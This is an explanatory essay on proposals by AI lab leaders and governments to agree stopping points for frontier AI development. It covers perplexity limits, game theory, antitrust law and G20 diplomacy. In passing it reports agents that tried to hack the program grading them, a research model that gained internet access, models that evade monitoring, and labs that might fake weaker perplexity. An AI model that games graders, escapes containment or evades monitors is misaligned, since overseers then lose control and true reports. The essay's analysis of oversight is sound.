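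Kaplan thinks this sort of evasion would be very easy for a lab, and Stein-Perlman agrees. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives unless a lab deliberately sabotages its own model. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. An honest lab would be unlikely to get a misleading perplexity score by accident, which can easily happen with benchmarks. Kaplan's complaint also applies to other measures of ability, since a lab could make its model fail a benchmark on purpose.

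An outside examiner could catch the crude tricks. The artificial errors in the example above would show up as a cluster of unusually bad guesses in an otherwise very good model. The examiner could also train the model a little further on ordinary text, and if the score quickly dropped by 0.06, the lab had probably manipulated the original figure. For either check, the lab would have to hand over the model as it was straight after pretraining and let the examiner choose the text. Labs with closed models don't normally show that version to anyone.

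## How rival labs and governments answered the call for limits

No lab has yet promised to keep to a limit like the one Pachocki called for. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his interview of 7 December with MIT Technology Review, in which he said, "We must establish a stopping point." According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki believes that the labs want to slow down, but that none has stopped because a company slowing down alone would risk handing control of the technology's future to one that carried on.

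### Why no lab wants to slow down first

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. The table below illustrates it with invented numbers. Two labs each decide once whether to slow down, without knowing what the other will do. A higher number means a better result for that lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
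| Lab A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This can happen even if neither lab is greedy, because A may sincerely think that the world is in more danger with B in the lead.

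An agreement can change the result by penalizing a lab that continues. Suppose a lab that breaks its promise has probability *p* of being caught by inspectors, and loses *c* if caught. Continuing is now worth 4 − *pc* if the other lab slows down and 1 − *pc* if it doesn't, so slowing down is better in both cases once *pc* is greater than 1. The penalty must be above 1 if inspectors catch every breach, and above 10 if they catch one in ten. The labs also need a shared measure to tell whether a lab has broken its promise. Pachocki has suggested a measure and Anthropic has suggested inspectors, but the penalty is mostly missing.

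The table may be too gloomy, however. If the people running the labs believe their own warnings, they might think winning a race is worse than slowing down together, in which case each 4 becomes a 2. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* then expects 3*q* from slowing down and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from continuing, so it should slow down if *q* is above one half. Enough confidence in its rival would make slowing down the better choice, even without a penalty for continuing. That confidence is harder to get with more labs. If a single lab can spoil the slowdown by continuing, a lab with four rivals who decide independently needs each of them to be about 84% likely to slow down. Zuckerberg's repeated refusals put Meta well below that.

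Real labs also get to choose again every few months. A lab that finds out a rival has cheated can start again, having lost only the time in between, which makes it less risky to go first. But this works only while the lab can still catch up. If self-improving AI could make a lead of a few months permanent, the lab would have no later chance to punish the cheat.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done alone

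Labs sometimes slow down without an agreement. On 18 August, in the month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", The Rupture Brief reports.

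The pause probably set OpenAI back slightly. At the faster of the two rates that METR estimated, OpenAI's log-perplexity falls by about 0.005 in 11 days, or 8% of the way from 0.76 to 0.70. This estimate assumes that the company made no progress during the pause, though its researchers could presumably still think about better methods.

OpenAI was also dealing with a specific fault. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models keep testing the containment, and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Managers can estimate how long repairs like these will take, but not how long it will take to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is the sort of advance Pachocki wants labs to wait for. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop for a couple of weeks when its own systems fail, but much weaker evidence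 that it would stop for a year because a model had become too capable.

Anthropic has gone a little further. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (its parameters), and that no particular security incident had prompted it. This is closer to what Pachocki has in mind, but a lab that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning.

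Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also have held back at the same time. Newsroom America relays a report that all three have paused their AI-powered research on cryptography while the National Security Agency considers restricting it. It doesn't mention an agreement between them, and each may have expected the government to step in. This research is also much easier to give up than general progress in AI, because the field is narrow and the danger is obvious, since a new way to break encryption could expose banks and governments everywhere.

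### Anthropic's plan

Pachocki's proposal builds on one from Anthropic. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

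He wants labs to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks the common objection that nobody would know how to use the extra time was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act sensibly on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the problems researchers need to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

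His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the access that employees have, including to the way it trains models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In the table's terms, the evaluators raise the probability of catching a lab that breaks its promise. They would also have a fair chance of noticing if a lab had deliberately made its perplexity look worse.

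Some critics saw self-interest in the call for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting whoever is already ahead. A slowdown could well have that effect. But Amodei also called on governments to make other labs accept evaluators, which isn't what one would expect from a company that wants to police itself. It matters more who would choose and pay the evaluators.

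On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and would control the pace of frontier AI more broadly. Legislation could impose penalties, which a voluntary agreement lacks. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

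Landymore reports that Anthropic has adopted a small speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a lab finishes a new model every two months, this slows it very little, because the previous model can keep helping during the wait. But if models could design their successors in a day, the wait would limit the lab to about 24 generations a year instead of 365. The rule would therefore slow the kind of runaway process that Wang fears, but hardly affect anything slower. Two weeks may also be too short to find out whether a model is safe to use for improving later ones.

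Amodei believes a lab can get its rivals to follow its example. He tells new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This would make the payoffs less bleak than in the table, since a lab that slowed down would gain something. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

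### Anthropic's reply to Pachocki

The exchange of perplexity scores was a modest success for this theory, though publishing scores is much easier for a lab than halting development at a given score. OpenAI went first this time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for publishing its scores and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Amodei welcomed the release as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Newsroom America. On 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, "responding in kind".

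Kaplan agreed with the aim but not with relying on perplexity, which he considers easy to manipulate and unable to capture the effects of later training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists three things he would track alongside it: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If a model can evade monitoring, the lab hasn't reached a milestone that depends on monitoring, whatever the model's perplexity.

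With several measures instead of a single number, the labs would have to decide whether to stop when a model passes the limit on any one measure or only when it passes all of them. The first rule might force a lab to stop because of one odd result. The second would let a lab continue as long as it kept one score below the limit, so it would look for the score that was easiest to keep down. The first rule seems clearly better for safety, but the labs would find it harder to accept.

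### Altman and Brockman's version

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes both. The first is that labs should have to show they have enough safeguards before they pass each new threshold, which is a general form of Pachocki's rule. The second is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

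This second idea goes beyond Pachocki's rule, under which a lab that reached every milestone could keep going indefinitely. Altman and Brockman doubt that safeguards will always be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". That is close to Wang's claim about a system a thousand times more capable than people, although the passages Faisal quotes don't mention Wang. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

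Perplexity can't measure how far AI is ahead of people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even fairly small language models of the time at predicting the next token, so by that standard AI passed humans years ago. A better test might be whether experts can still follow and check what a system does. Nobody can read the 250,000 pages of explanation that came with the Riemann proof, but Altman and Brockman name no threshold, so it isn't clear whether they would say the model behind it is already too far ahead.

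OpenAI's principles don't name an enforcer or a law, and The Rupture Brief notes that they mention no outside verifier. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a little harsh, because a regulator or a rival can now hold OpenAI to its principles, but at present the principles would not stop any lab from training any model.

The essay's firmest statement is that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman think every lab should be willing to make this commitment. It would be easy to make, because each lab would judge for itself whether its work gave up control, and presumably all of them think it doesn't. OpenAI also still describes a fully automated researcher as its "North Star", according to Newsroom America.

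OpenAI had already raised the idea of waiting for others in its statement *Our principles*. The company expected periods in which it would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Pachocki then suggested how the labs could tell that such a period had arrived.

### Google DeepMind, SpaceX and the Chinese labs

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Trent. Karpf also describes Altman and Musk as favourable. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is a much weaker commitment than accepting a particular limit, though. Newsroom America reports a reply to Pachocki only from Anthropic, and none from Google DeepMind, SpaceX's AI division or any Chinese lab. Those labs may have replied elsewhere, but Google had evidently not published its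 scores by 30 November, when Mowshowitz was still asking for them.

The Chinese labs would be the hardest to include. Amodei leaves them to his third step, which depends on governments. If only American labs agreed, a Chinese lab would continue while they slowed down. How much that matters depends on how far behind it is and how long the others wait. A lab that trails by six months can't take the lead during a six-week delay, but it could during a pause that lasts until someone invents a new way to monitor AI.

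### Would an agreement between labs be legal?

Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The most likely obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but restrict output, without weighing its benefits. They are more lenient about technical standards, where they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement among labs to run the same perplexity test and publish the results would look like a technical standard, while an agreement not to build a better model would look much more like a restriction on output.

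Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Agreements about research can also break the law. In 1969, American carmakers settled a Justice Department case that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The labs could argue that, unlike the carmakers, they want to hold back something harmful, but a court might well tell them to take that argument to Congress.

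A lab can safely set a limit for itself. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's proposal, labs could "individually" use the measure and "each adopt" the limits. But if one lab publicly invited the others to choose the same limit and several did, a plaintiff could argue that they had made an agreement. Another lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

The US government could remove most of the antitrust risk of an agreement between labs to stop. Labs are allowed to lobby together for a law requiring them to stop at a certain point, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act offers a quicker route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which the Act defines broadly, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power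 in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for AI would require the Trump administration to want a slowdown, and the protection would not extend to competition law in Europe.

### Britain's bid for a G20 compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also called for limits of a sort on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

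Andy Burnham was already seeking a global AI deal through the UK's G20 presidency two months before Wang or Pachocki published, so his plan was not a response to either of them. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, when Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. By late November, having spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing, he had more to say about self-improvement and warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement.

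Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. None of these limits how capable a model may become. The first comes closest, because a government could refuse to allow a model that nobody knew how to stop. The third is similar to Amodei's evaluators and would help with verification.

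It would be hard to say today that any lab has met the first guardrail for much stronger models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is also a problem for Pachocki's milestones, because if a well-staffed government institute can't yet tell whether a safety method will keep working, a lab assessing its own methods probably can't either.

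The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it a big advantage over an agreement between American labs. But it works by consensus, has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Its leaders usually meet late in the year, so a compact might not arrive until the end of 2027. Pachocki expects that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could begin as early as that year. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and labs could adopt those without waiting for a summit.

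### Washington and Beijing

Newsroom America reports no reply to Pachocki from the American or the Chinese government. The closest thing to an American policy on the subject is still the White House Accord of September. Because the accord is voluntary, building on it could suit Trump, who opposes robust regulation, but it would not protect a lab from a rival that ignored any standards the others agreed to.

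During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praises those steps, and Britain's spy chief has also called for crisis hotlines with China. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, and officials who use it for small incidents may come to trust each other a little more. But neither side has to reveal what it is training, so American labs can't use the hotline to find out whether their Chinese rivals have slowed down.
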